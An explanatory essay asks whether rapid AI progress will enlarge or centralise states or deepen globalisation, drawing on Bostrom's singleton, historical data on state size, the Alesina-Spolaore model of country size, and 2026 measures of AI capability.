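# Does rapid AI development push societies toward globalisation, centralisation or hyper-globalisation?

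## What globalisation, hyper-globalisation and centralisation mean

Globalisation is growth in the exchange of goods, services, capital, people and ideas across national borders. Centralisation is the share of decisions within a state or firm that the people at the top make. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that rapid progress in the technology will bring more of both, and a few expect it to lead to larger states or even a single world authority. Others expect rival trading blocs, or a world in which small states do better than they used to. These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. A government can open its borders to trade while its capital takes over the work of its provinces, and neither change makes the country bigger.

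The question matters most for who governs in the long run. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He observes that a badly run state in a world of many states faces outside pressure. Rivals overtake it, some of its people emigrate, foreign technology arrives, and reformers can point to a neighbour that does better. A bad singleton would face none of this, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. Bostrom also saw an advantage in a single authority, which could stop arms races that separate states cannot, and he thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually. Whether or not he is right about that, a government that oppresses everyone is a much bigger problem than one that oppresses six million people in the same way but has freer neighbours.

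### The terms and how to measure them

Economists usually measure globalisation by dividing the sum of a country's exports and imports by its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produces in a year. A small economy buys a larger share of its goods and services abroad because it is small, so a high ratio is weaker evidence of open policy in Luxembourg than it would be in Brazil. Measures of foreign investment, migration and data flows cover what this ratio leaves out.

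Hyper-globalisation has two meanings. For some economists it is a fact about trade volumes. Subramanian and Kessler (2013), in *Twenty-first Century Trade Integration in Eight Figures*, divided the years since 1870 into four phases and gave the name to the latest, in which trade grew substantially faster than world GDP and came to equal about a third of it. The World Economic Forum's *How much can trade really tell us about growth?* (2014) puts the growth of trade at about twice that of output from 1990 to 2008. Then the pattern reversed. Goldberg and Reed (2023) note that trade has grown more slowly than GDP since 2008–2009, and in the same year Subramanian and Kessler, now writing with Emanuele Properzi, called a paper *Trade hyperglobalization is dead. Long live...?*

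In the other sense, integration becomes hyper-globalisation when common rules or market pressure take policy choices away from national governments. The economist Dani Rodrik uses the word this way, and argues that a country cannot combine such integration with both national sovereignty and democratic politics. In Social Europe's *Hyperglobalization 2.0* (2026), the legal scholar Nicolás Perrone credits Rodrik with showing how the World Trade Organization, free-trade agreements and investment treaties narrowed the room for domestic policy. Perrone argues that speed matters too, because the AI boom is pushing data, computing and minerals across borders faster even as governments raise trade barriers. He may well be right about these flows, though he gives no figures. Even so, faster flows alone would not show that any government had lost a policy choice.

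Loss of choice is hard to measure. A researcher can count the policies that treaties rule out, or check whether countries' tax rates on mobile capital converge. The strongest evidence is a case where voters back a policy and their government finds that it cannot carry out the policy without consequences it is unwilling to accept.

Unit size is the number of people, or the amount of territory, that one highest-level government covers. For a firm, it is the output that the firm controls. Population, area and sales measure it well enough. Centralisation is the share of decisions within a unit, whatever its size, that are made at the top. The central government's share of public spending is easy to find but can be a misleading measure of centralisation. In China, local governments do most of the spending, but the Communist Party leadership in Beijing picks the provincial leaders. A fair measure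 has to include who appoints local officials and whether they may refuse an instruction. A singleton, the largest possible unit, does not have to be a dictatorship run from one office. Bostrom wrote that it "need not be monolithic", and a democratic world republic full of independent groups with their own goals would also qualify.

Fragmentation can be political or economic, so the term always needs an adjective. Political fragmentation is a rise in the number of independent states. Economic fragmentation is the division of trade and technology into blocs, and its sign is that trade weakens between blocs while holding up within them. A general slowdown in trade is not enough to show it. As the World Economic Forum article points out, people spend more on restaurant meals, health care and other things that hardly cross borders as they grow richer, so trade could lag behind output even without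 trade barriers. Political and economic fragmentation also don't have to happen together. The Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states in 1991, early in the period when trade was growing twice as fast as output.

### Five hard cases

A small country that is very open to trade can be either centralised or decentralised. Singapore has about six million people, and its exports and imports add up to roughly three times its GDP. Switzerland has about nine million, and its trade also exceeds its GDP. Yet Singapore has no provinces and no separately elected city government, while Switzerland leaves schools, policing and much of taxation to its 26 cantons. Even a city the size of Singapore could decentralise, since the canton of Zurich has about a quarter of Singapore's population and some 160 communes that set their own tax rates.

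North Korea is small compared with its neighbours, but its 26 million people outnumber those of Singapore and Switzerland combined. It trades little, mostly with China, and its leadership decides nearly everything. A centralised state can be almost closed, like North Korea, or almost completely open, like Singapore.

Switzerland also illustrates the difference between centralisation and hyper-globalisation. In 2014 its voters approved quotas on immigration. Quotas would have breached an agreement on free movement with the European Union (EU), and other agreements on access to the EU's market depended on that one. In 2016 the Swiss parliament therefore passed a much weaker law. The cantons had lost no power to the federal government in Bern, but the risk of losing market access had kept the country as a whole from fully carrying out its voters' decision.

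In the EU, the size of the political unit depends on the decision. The 27 member states share one external tariff and one set of market rules for about 450 million people, and no member may sign its own tariff deal. But the EU's budget is only about 1% of its members' income, whereas national governments together spend around half, chiefly on pensions, health and schools that they run themselves. Even a member as small as Malta runs its own pensions. An arrangement in which separate states share market rules but keep their own public services is usually called an international union. Because different decisions can be made at different levels, a prediction that AI will produce "larger units" is clear only if it specifies which decisions those units would make.

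The last case is a firm, the AI company Anthropic, which released two versions of one underlying model in November 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations that want Mythos for work in those fields have to apply. When people in many countries use such a model, that is globalisation. One company decides where to draw the line between the two versions, which is centralisation within a firm, without any growth of the state. Whether it is also hyper-globalisation depends on the alternatives. A ministry that dislikes the terms keeps its choice if it can switch suppliers or run a model whose files anyone can download. If it has no adequate substitute, a foreign company's rules bind it much as a treaty would, even though it has not signed one.

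### The argument as a chain

Arguments that AI will change the scale of government tend to share a structure, which runs roughly as follows.

Cost premise: AI changes what it costs to know things, to coordinate people, to coerce them and to trade with them.

Scale premise: These costs shape the scale at which an organisation works best.

Selection premise: Competition or deliberate choice moves societies toward that scale.

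Conclusion: AI moves societies toward a new scale of organisation.

The conclusion does not imply a direction, because technical progress can make it either cheaper or more expensive to keep watch on people. Bostrom lists surveillance and AI among the technologies that might help a singleton to form, and cryptography among those that might hinder it. The trade surge after 1990 is a useful test of the first two premises. The blog Conversable Economist (2013), discussing Subramanian and Kessler's work, attributes the surge more to cheaper information and communication than to cheaper transport, which had helped to drive earlier surges. This is decent support for the idea that information costs affect the scale of markets, but it does not support the idea that cheaper information leads to larger states, since the number of states rose in the same years.

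The scale premise also doesn't specify whom the scale is best for. A ruler who wants tax revenue and a citizen who wants a say in how the government spends it may prefer states of very different sizes. The selection premise requires a process that moves borders or powers, such as war or treaty-making. Without one, costs can change a great deal while borders and powers stay the same.

The main arguments lean on different premises and concern different outcomes:

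| Argument | Premise it supports | Outcome it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier technologies enlarged political units | Scale and selection | Unit size |
| Countries balance the savings of size against disagreement over policy | Scale | Unit size |
| AI gives a central office the local knowledge it lacked | Cost (knowing) | Centralisation |
| Computing has changed how large firms and cities grow | Cost (coordinating) and scale | Unit size of firms, concentration in cities |
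| AI lets rulers depend on fewer soldiers and officials | Cost (coercing) | Centralisation |
| A lead in AI lets one power dominate the others | Selection, by competition | Unit size, up to a singleton |
| AI makes cross-border business cheaper, or gives rivals a reason to restrict it | Cost (trading) | Globalisation or economic fragmentation |
| Shared dangers lead governments to common rules | Selection, by choice | Hyper-globalisation |

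The rows are easy to confuse. For example, if AI lets a ruler dismiss most of his officials, that is a reason to expect more centralisation inside his state, but not yet to expect the state to grow.

### Rapid AI development in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR updated the series in November with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable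 Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 150 on this index, and Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Some evidence suggests that AI is also speeding up its own development. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

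The pace in these figures is more reliable than the levels. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The estimate for Anthropic rests largely on trust, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative. Tests also favour tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none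 of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far below what a twelve-hour horizon might suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He has a point about the level, but OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months, from 23% in March. A larger gap for questions about the scale of government is that none of these measures tracks the costs in the cost premise. A model's score on software tasks is at best indirect evidence of how much cheaper it has become to run a ministry or watch a population.

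## Has technology made political units larger in the past?

The earliest human groups had a few dozen members, and the governments of India and China now each rule about 1.4 billion people. Bostrom bases part of his case for an eventual singleton on this history, and his argument runs roughly as follows.

People have organised themselves at ever higher levels, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now multinational organisations, regional alliances and international governing bodies.

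Continuation premise: The trend will continue.

Limit premise: The trend ends in a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

Conclusion: Life that began on Earth will eventually form a singleton.

The premise that political units have grown larger is sound up to the nation state, but the later entries on the list are a different kind of organisation. Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control taxation and the allocation of territory. Most nation states can do something like this within their own borders. The United Nations cannot tax anyone, and members of a regional alliance can leave it. The growth of such bodies is good evidence of more cooperation between states, but much weaker evidence that political units are still getting larger.

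The limit premise needs more support than Bostrom gives it. The number of independent powers could fall for centuries and then stop at two or five, for instance because each survivor could deter the others from attacking. Bostrom also defines a singleton very broadly. His definition would include a world in which all advanced cultures came to share the same values, or one in which a self-enforcing moral code spread to everyone. This breadth makes his conclusion more likely to come true, but the past growth of states is not evidence for a singleton of this kind, which could form without any change in borders.

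Bostrom himself notes that cryptography may hinder a singleton, although he applies this only to singletons that rely on strong central control. His point weakens the premise that political units will keep getting larger. If some technologies favour large units and others hinder them, the trend will continue only as long as those that favour large units have the greater effect.

### Attempts to date a world state

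Several scholars have tried to work out when the trend would end. The political scientist Rein Taagepera made the most careful attempt. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured the areas of states and empires on historical maps covering 5,000 years. A plain count of independent units would not have worked, since nobody knows how many villages governed themselves in 3000 BC. He used an "effective number" instead:

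N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one state's share of the world's land or population. If four states hold a quarter each, N is 4. If one holds 70% and the other three hold 10% each, N is only about 1.9, because one state dominates. Very small states hardly affect N, so gaps in the early records don't change it much.

Measured by area, the effective number of political units, N, fell from perhaps a million before the first states to 24 in 1995. Taagepera found that the curve N = 1300e^(−0.0019t), where t is the year AD, fits the decline well. On this curve, N halves about every 365 years and reaches 1 around the year 3800. Measured by population, N fell from about a thousand to 15, and the fitted curve reaches 1 around 4300. He also reports earlier forecasts, some of which put a world state much sooner. One came from the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, whose *From Autonomous Villages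 to the State* called the growth of political units an "irresistible trend".

| Forecast | What it extrapolates | Date of a single world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Sizes of the largest empires | 50% chance by 2200 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of independent political units | About 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number by area | About 3800 |
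| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number by population | About 4300 |

A gap of two thousand years between forecasts of the same event suggests that they are unreliable. The dates also shift within a single research programme. In *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (2024), Taagepera and Miroslav Nemčok moved the date by area slightly earlier, to 3700, and the date by population seven centuries later, to 5000. They warn that "projections are not predictions".

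Taagepera made much of the criticism himself. He pointed out that Naroll had assumed there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years later. He also noted that record-breaking empires often grew by claiming nearly empty land, such as steppe, the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. States have now divided up all such land outside Antarctica, so any future record-breaker would have to grow at the expense of another state. Finally, he admitted that nobody had yet built a model that derives the curve from its supposed causes. Without one, there is little reason to expect the rate of the last five thousand years to hold for the next two thousand.

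The most damaging evidence is in his population series, where N had already fallen to about 5 around the year 100, in the age of Rome and Han China. It reached about 5 again after 1800, but by 1995 it was back up at 15, more than twice what the fitted curve implies for that year. Gunpowder, printing, steam engines and the telegraph all arrived in between, yet the world's people were no more concentrated in a few large states in 1995 than in the year 100. The area series did keep falling, but a forecast about who will govern humanity should give more weight to population than to land area.

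A smooth curve also misdescribes how states grew. Taagepera found three sudden increases in their size, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. He attributed the second largely to better methods of governing at a distance. The Persian empire, for example, carried messages through relay stations and gave provincial governors real power without letting them become independent princes. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* applies an idea from research on cities to such jumps. A city can grow to a certain limit and no further until conditions change, and the same may be true of states. If so, the date of a world state depends on when the limit next rises, which a curve fitted to earlier jumps cannot predict.

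A weaker version of the trend premise still holds. According to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, increases in the complexity of societies have been more common than decreases. This makes it reasonable to expect some large states in the future, but gives little reason to expect only one.

### The number of states since 1820

Records are better for the last two centuries. *Globalization and Political Structure* (Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, 2022) reports that the world had 125 sovereign states in 1820, 54 on the eve of the First World War, and more than 190 in recent years. International trade grew from about 2% of world output in 1820 to 8% a century later, fell to 5% between the wars, and passed 20% by 2010. States therefore became fewer and larger during the first expansion of trade, but smaller and more numerous during the second. The paper argues that this happened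 because countries first widened their markets by becoming larger, and later by joining international unions.

The number of states fell while steamships, railways and the telegraph spread, then rose while jet aircraft, container ships and the internet spread. Transport and communication became cheaper in both periods, so the reversal is a serious problem for any simple theory that cheap communication enlarges states.

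Much of the fall in the number of states before 1914 came from colonial conquest, and an empire counts as one state however many peoples it rules. The British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land at its peak, but it ruled an Indian principality with its own prince very differently from Kent. The count also depends on how a state is defined. The Correlates of War dataset, which is widely used by academics, lists only 23 states in 1816 because for that period it requires diplomatic recognition by Britain and France. By its count, the number of states rose during the nineteenth century.

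Because populations grew inside existing borders, the average state has more people than ever, even though there are more than three times as many states as in 1913. Dividing the world's population by the number of states gives an average of about 8 million people in 1820, 33 million in 1913 and 43 million today. The average state's share of humanity, however, has fallen from nearly 2% to about 0.5% since 1913. India and China each govern more people than lived in the whole world in 1820. Governments have become able to run very large units, but most peoples who had the chance to leave one did so.

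The count also omits alliances and informal control. Taagepera left post-war Poland and Hungary out of the Russian empire because they remained formally separate states, although Moscow held great power over both. Both formal and real independence seem to have spread since 1914, formal independence very widely and real independence less than the count suggests.

This should not change one's view of the long-run trend very much if states are measured by area. The effective number of states was only 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, whereas Taagepera's curve implies about 33 for that year. The breakup of the empires brought the number back towards the curve, so by that measure a defender of the trend can fairly call the twentieth century a correction.

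### Agriculture, war and the Seshat study

Curves and counts don't show what makes states grow. The largest statistical study of the causes uses Seshat, a databank of features of past societies recorded in a standard form. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) analysed 373 societies from 35 areas between 9600 BC and AD 1900. They chose the areas so that each of ten world regions included places where complex societies arose early, late and in between.

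They measured the scale of a society (its population, territory and largest settlement), the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialised its government was. They then took 17 possible causes from rival theories and tested more than 100,000 combinations. A cause had to predict how complex a society would be a century later, after allowing for how complex it already was. This is a much better test than checking whether large states and good weapons occur together, since a large state might simply be able to afford better weapons.

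The arrival of iron weapons and cavalry was the strongest predictor of all three measures. Productive agriculture and a long history of farming also helped. The general sophistication of military technology predicted hierarchy and government, but its separate effect on scale was not statistically significant. Irrigation, trade, money, public works and information systems such as writing had no consistent effect. The result for information systems bears most on AI, because the theory that states grow by getting better at handling information is the closest historical parallel to the claim that AI will enlarge them. Turchin and his colleagues accept that such systems probably helped maintain large states once they existed, but find no sign that they drove the growth.

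The cases fit this picture reasonably well. In each major region of Eurasia, very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did. In Hawaii, Kamehameha I united the islands soon after Western weapons became available. Farming alone was not enough, since 23% of the regions where it was common by 500 BC had produced no large state by 1500. But according to the study, the largest empires stayed at around 3 million square kilometres for nearly two thousand years after cavalry spread. This is hard to reconcile with Taagepera's figures of 11 million square kilometres for the Islamic Caliphate and 24 million for the Mongol empire.

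Big Think reports two objections from other anthropologists. William Taylor noted that archaeologists are still unsure when people first rode horses, so the dating of the main variable is uncertain. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder doubted that cavalry could explain empires that arose 300 to 400 years later. Her doubt is fair for any single case, but the same delay appeared in several regions and again after gunpowder. The Inca are harder to explain, because they built a very large empire without iron or horses. Turchin and his colleagues point out that the Inca had a domesticated transport animal, the llama. That explanation is plausible, but it suggests that moving supplies mattered as much as fighting on horseback.

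It seems fairly clear that military technology made states larger, rather than larger states spreading the technology. *Rise of the war machines*, another Seshat study, covers the spread of military technology over almost 10,000 years. World population, connections between regions, and key inventions such as horse riding predicted that spread, while the size of a state and the quality of its government played no major role.

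The quality of the data is a bigger worry. In *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues (2020) criticised an earlier Seshat paper on religion. The dispute concerned how far research assistants rather than experts had coded the data, and whether the team had copied values from one period to another. Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues (2020) defended their methods in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*, but retracted the religion paper in 2021. Independent checks are scarce. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* lists eight quantitative works on the growth of social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat. The finding that war mattered more than information is the best available, but it relies largely on historical data coded by one group.

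### Similar technology, different states

The Seshat data stop at 1900, so they cover little of the age of railways and telegraphs. Taagepera thought the telegraph helped hold huge empires together, but did not test this. There is a good study of railways in one country, Sweden. *Railroads and Reform* (2022), by Alexandra Cermeño, Kerstin Enflo and Johannes Lindvall, uses local school records from the nineteenth century. Where national school inspectors could travel by train, more children attended permanent public schools, and more of them seem to have studied nation-building subjects such as history and geography. Where inspectors could not travel by train, local and religious authorities kept more control.

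This is persuasive evidence that faster travel can strengthen a central government, but it concerns centralisation, not the size of political units. Sweden did not get bigger, and Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, when both countries had railways and telegraphs.

China and Europe provide a comparison on a much larger scale. Both had iron, cavalry and writing, and later gunpowder, which China had first. The state of Qin used light cavalry to conquer its rivals and unified China in 221 BC. Dynasties fell many times after that, but a new one usually reunited most of the country. Europe never recovered the unity it had under Rome. By Taagepera's measurements, Charlemagne's empire covered 1.2 million square kilometres at its height in 814, about a quarter of the area of Tang China a century earlier, and his grandsons divided it for good in 843.

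*The Size of Polities in Historical Political Economy* (Moriguchi and Sng, 2022) surveys research on why states differ in size. In a related paper, *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng argue that China faced one severe threat, from the nomads of the northern steppe, and that a single large state was the best defence against it. They argue that Europe faced smaller threats from several directions, which would have been hard to defend against from one distant capital.

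*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, simulates the growth of states on a detailed map of Eurasia. Mountains and other barriers were enough on their own to produce a divided Europe and a unified China, but so was the location of good farmland, because northern China had one large fertile core. Since either factor can produce this pattern, the simulation cannot show which one caused it historically.

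Technology still mattered. The nomads were dangerous because they fought on horseback, so cavalry, which had helped Qin to conquer its neighbours, also gave later dynasties a reason to stay united. Its effect depended on where the horsemen were. A forecast based on cavalry alone would have been right about China and wrong about Europe for well over a thousand years.

### The forecast that computing would shrink states

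In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), the investment writer James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*, predicted the opposite of Bostrom. They held that the size of governments depends on the returns to violence. Industrial wealth consisted of factories and mines, which a large state could defend and tax. In the information age, they argued, wealth would increasingly consist of knowledge and encrypted digital money, which no government could easily seize. Skilled people would move to wherever taxes were lowest, and governments would have to compete for them as firms compete for customers. Large nation states would lose revenue and break up, a forecast that takes Bostrom's point about cryptography much further.

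Parts of this have held up well. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected private digital money more than a decade before Bitcoin, and many people now do work online that once required them to be in an office. Governments have also competed for mobile capital. The average corporate tax rate in the rich countries of the OECD fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24% in recent years.

Their main prediction has failed so far. Total taxes in those countries average about a third of GDP, much as they did in 1997. Only three new states have joined the United Nations since then (East Timor, Montenegro and South Sudan), and each became independent after a referendum unrelated to encrypted wealth. Meanwhile, governments have used computers to find hidden money. More than a hundred jurisdictions now automatically exchange information about foreigners' bank accounts, and police have recovered large amounts of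 stolen Bitcoin by tracing payments on its public ledger.

Davidson and Rees-Mogg were wrong to treat wealth as if it could leave the physical world entirely. The owner of a digital fortune still lives in a house, needs a passport, and usually has to go through a bank or an exchange to spend the money. A government that can reach any of these can generally collect its tax. The two writers expected the change within a few decades, but the breakup of large states has slowed since they wrote. Thirty years may be too short to rule out a slower change, since large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry.

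### What technology permits

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2007) calls technology a "key determinant of the ground rules" of civilisation, but adds that people may use a new capability in unexpected ways or not at all. The evidence on the size of states supports a similarly moderate view. Technology can set a fairly firm upper limit on how large a state becomes. The Aztecs had good weapons and a capital of at least 150,000 people, but they had to move troops and supplies on foot, so they could not have built an empire the size of Rome's. They controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres.

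Technology limits how large a state can grow, but it has much less effect on size below that limit. Terrain, enemies and the wishes of the governed kept Europe divided while China was united, and later broke up empires that had the technology to stay together. By 1925 Britain could govern a quarter of the world's land with ships and telegraphs. The speed of communication has probably not limited the size of states for at least a century, and the number of states has more than tripled in that time.

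This is a reason to doubt that AI will enlarge states merely by making administration cheaper. AI might still do so, because it could take over some of the work of reading messages and deciding what to do, which the telegraph left to officials. Even so, cavalry enlarged states by changing who could conquer whom, and a technology that only made existing governments more efficient would not do that.

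## What determines the size of countries, and where AI enters

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) sets out the standard economic model of country size, which is based on a trade-off. A large country spreads the fixed costs of government over more taxpayers, but it also contains more people who dislike what the government does. If AI makes a government cheaper to set up, people gain less from sharing one and can better afford a smaller country that suits them. The model therefore implies that cheaper administration leads to smaller states, whereas many people expect larger ones because better tools let an office manage more territory.

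### The cost of government and the cost of disagreement

Imagine that the world's people live evenly along a line of length 1. A person's place on the line stands for where she lives and also for the kind of government she prefers, so neighbours want similar policies and people at opposite ends want very different ones. N countries of equal length divide the line between them, and each has its government in the middle. The model needs three more symbols:

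- g is the benefit a person gets from a government whose policies are exactly what she wants.
- a is the fraction of that benefit she loses for each unit of distance between her and her government.
- k is the fixed cost of running one government, however many people it serves.

Each country has length 1/N, so the distance to the government runs from zero in the middle to 1/(2N) at the border, and averages 1/(4N). The average heterogeneity cost, which is what people lose when they share a government whose policies differ from those they prefer, is therefore ga/(4N). N governments cost kN in total. The model counts the whole population as 1, so kN is also the cost per head. Adding the two gives

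C(N) = ga/(4N) + kN

More countries mean less disagreement within each, but more governments to pay for. The total is lowest when one more country would save exactly as much disagreement as it adds in administration. Setting the derivative to zero gives ga/(4N²) = k, and so the efficient number of countries is

N* = √(ga/4k)

AI could raise or lower the number of countries. For illustration, let ga be 16 and k be 0.04. Then N* is 10, and each of the two costs is 0.4 per head. If AI cuts the fixed cost of government, k, to 0.01, N* rises to 20. If AI instead reduces disagreement, so that ga falls to 4, N* falls to 5. If it does both, N* stays at 10. AI therefore favours smaller countries only if it cuts the fixed cost of government by a larger proportion than the cost of disagreement.

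The square root also means that the number of countries responds only weakly to changes in the fixed cost of government. AI would have to cut that cost by three-quarters to double the number of countries. If the present 193 members of the United Nations were the efficient number, halving the fixed cost would raise it to about 273.

*The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) reviews evidence that larger countries save on government but face more disagreement over policy. Governments of smaller countries tend to spend a larger share of GDP, as expected if some costs do not shrink with the population. Research on Japanese municipalities also found large savings from size. For disagreement, the review cites the genetic, linguistic and cultural distances between the peoples of the former Yugoslavia, which help to explain the pattern and timing of its breakup. In Africa, ethnic groups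 that colonial borders split between countries have suffered longer and more devastating civil wars. The evidence on savings is stronger because spending appears in public accounts, while researchers have to infer from language or ancestry how much people mind their government's policies.

Checking whether small countries are more homogeneous than large ones is a poor test of the model, because peoples who disagree strongly may form small countries that remain quite divided. Spolaore compares countries to houses before central heating. People in cold places built small houses, but these may still have been colder than large houses in warmer places.

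### Why voters may choose too many countries

N* is the number that minimises the average cost, but a vote may not produce it, because each person's vote counts equally however much they gain or lose. Suppose one country covers the whole line and its people vote on splitting it into two equal halves. The split cuts the average distance to a government from 1/4 to 1/8, so it is efficient only if ga/8 exceeds k, the cost of the extra government, that is, if ga is more than 8k. But everyone in the two outer quarters of the line, half the population, ends up 1/4 closer to a government. They gain ga/4 each, so they favour the split if ga is more than 4k. Once ga is slightly above 4k, they and some of their neighbours form a majority and outvote the people near the old capital, who lose the most.

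For larger numbers of countries, the same calculation gives a voting outcome of about √(ga/2k), 41% more than N*. This agrees with Alesina and Spolaore's conclusion that there will be inefficiently many countries without a suitable redistribution scheme. The table applies both formulas to the illustrative figures, rounding to whole countries.

| Case | ga | k | Efficient number | Number under voting |
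|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16 | 0.04 | 10 | 14 |
| Cheaper government | 16 | 0.01 | 20 | 28 |
| Less disagreement | 4 | 0.04 | 5 | 7 |
| Both | 4 | 0.01 | 10 | 14 |

People who want to keep a country together could pay the others not to leave. Spolaore models a union of three equal regions, North, Centre and South, in which the Centre's preferred policies win every vote. Sharing one government saves each person two-thirds of the fixed cost per head of a separate regional government. North and South want to leave once their heterogeneity cost exceeds this saving, but a breakup is efficient only if that cost exceeds the whole fixed cost per head. Between these two thresholds, a payment from the Centre would leave everyone better off than separation would.

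Such payments are rare, partly because it is hard to measure how much a region dislikes its government, and partly because the government can stop paying once the region has agreed to stay. Italy dealt with the second problem in its German-speaking province of Bolzano by signing a treaty with Austria in 1971. The treaty promised the province more autonomy and sent disputes to the International Court of Justice. AI might make people's preferences easier to measure, but it would not make a government's promise to keep paying any more believable.

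If the Centre refuses to let the others go, the same costs affect the odds of a war of secession. Let r be the heterogeneity cost divided by the fixed cost per head. In Spolaore's example, the rebels win with probability (3r − 2)/(3r − 1), which rises with r because they have more to fight for relative to what the Centre would lose. At r = 0.8 the probability is 29%. If AI halved the fixed cost of government, r would double to 1.6 and the probability would rise to 74%. These numbers assume that spending on weapons is equally effective on both sides. An AI system that mainly helped the central army could easily reverse the result.

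The bias towards too many countries is not universal. Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, uses a similar line but lets voters choose how much their government spends. He finds that countries are always too small when public services are close substitutes for things people buy privately, such as medicines and school books. When they are poor substitutes, as defence is, countries may also be too large. The 41% figure therefore depends on simple assumptions, and one shouldn't read much into it. Etro also suggests that states multiplied in the twentieth century partly because governments had begun to provide health care, education and social security, where larger countries save less and people disagree more.

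### Which costs AI would change

The symbol k covers only the costs that a government pays regardless of its population, such as writing a tax code, running a central bank and keeping embassies abroad. Costs that rise in step with the population don't affect the best size of a country. If AI tutors cut the cost of each school place by the same amount in a country of one million people and a country of a hundred million, neither has a new reason to merge or split. Most public money goes on pensions, health and schools, which cost more as the population grows, so even very large savings from AI might reduce k only slightly.

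Small states can also share a fixed cost without merging. Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, built X-Road, a system that lets government databases exchange information, and has developed the software jointly with Finland since 2017. If governments can copy each other's AI tools in this way, a small country will need less money to run a full set of public offices.

AI also brings a large fixed cost, because training a leading model costs the same whether a million people use it or a billion. This raises k for any government that believes it must have its own model, which favours large countries. If a government is content to rent a model, it pays roughly in proportion to use, so the country's size matters much less. Which case is closer to reality depends mainly on whether small states can trust foreign suppliers.

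Defence has always been the most important fixed cost. A large state can protect each citizen more cheaply, but this advantage matters less when international conflict is less likely. Alesina and Spolaore therefore argue in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* that we should expect countries to break up as the risk of conflict falls. By the same reasoning, an AI arms race would favour larger countries. However, it might only produce larger alliances, because small states can rely on a big one for protection, as many now rely on the United States. Alesina and Spolaore also find that when large countries break up, there are more borders to fight over, so regional conflicts may become more common and the saving on defence is smaller than people had hoped.

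AI could also change the cost of disagreement, which is a in the line model. Governments have long tried to lower it by teaching their citizens a common language, history and loyalty, which political scientists call nation-building. Fouka and Reich (2025) discuss nation-building and AI in a chapter of *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*. An AI tutor could do this teaching more cheaply than a village school, since it can teach every child the national curriculum and correct their use of the official language. But the same software can teach in a minority language that has too few speakers to support its own teachers and textbooks, which would help the minority stay distinct.

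Fouka's earlier research provides good evidence that pressure to assimilate can also increase the differences a state is trying to remove. It examined American states that banned German from their schools after the First World War. German-Americans who grew up under the bans were more likely to marry within their group and to give their children German names, and less likely to volunteer in the Second World War. An AI tutor that parents saw as a tool of the central government might well have the same effect.

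AI might also help states accommodate differences among their citizens without removing them. If software translates every form and every lesson, living in a state with ten languages may disadvantage a minority much less than it does today, making larger countries easier to accept. However, AI can't tailor the army or foreign policy to each citizen, because a country has only one of each. A larger state of this kind would not have to be more centralised. If towns choose their own curricula and AI makes that affordable, the state can grow while its central government decides less. But if a ministry writes all the options, it keeps control even though services vary from place to place.

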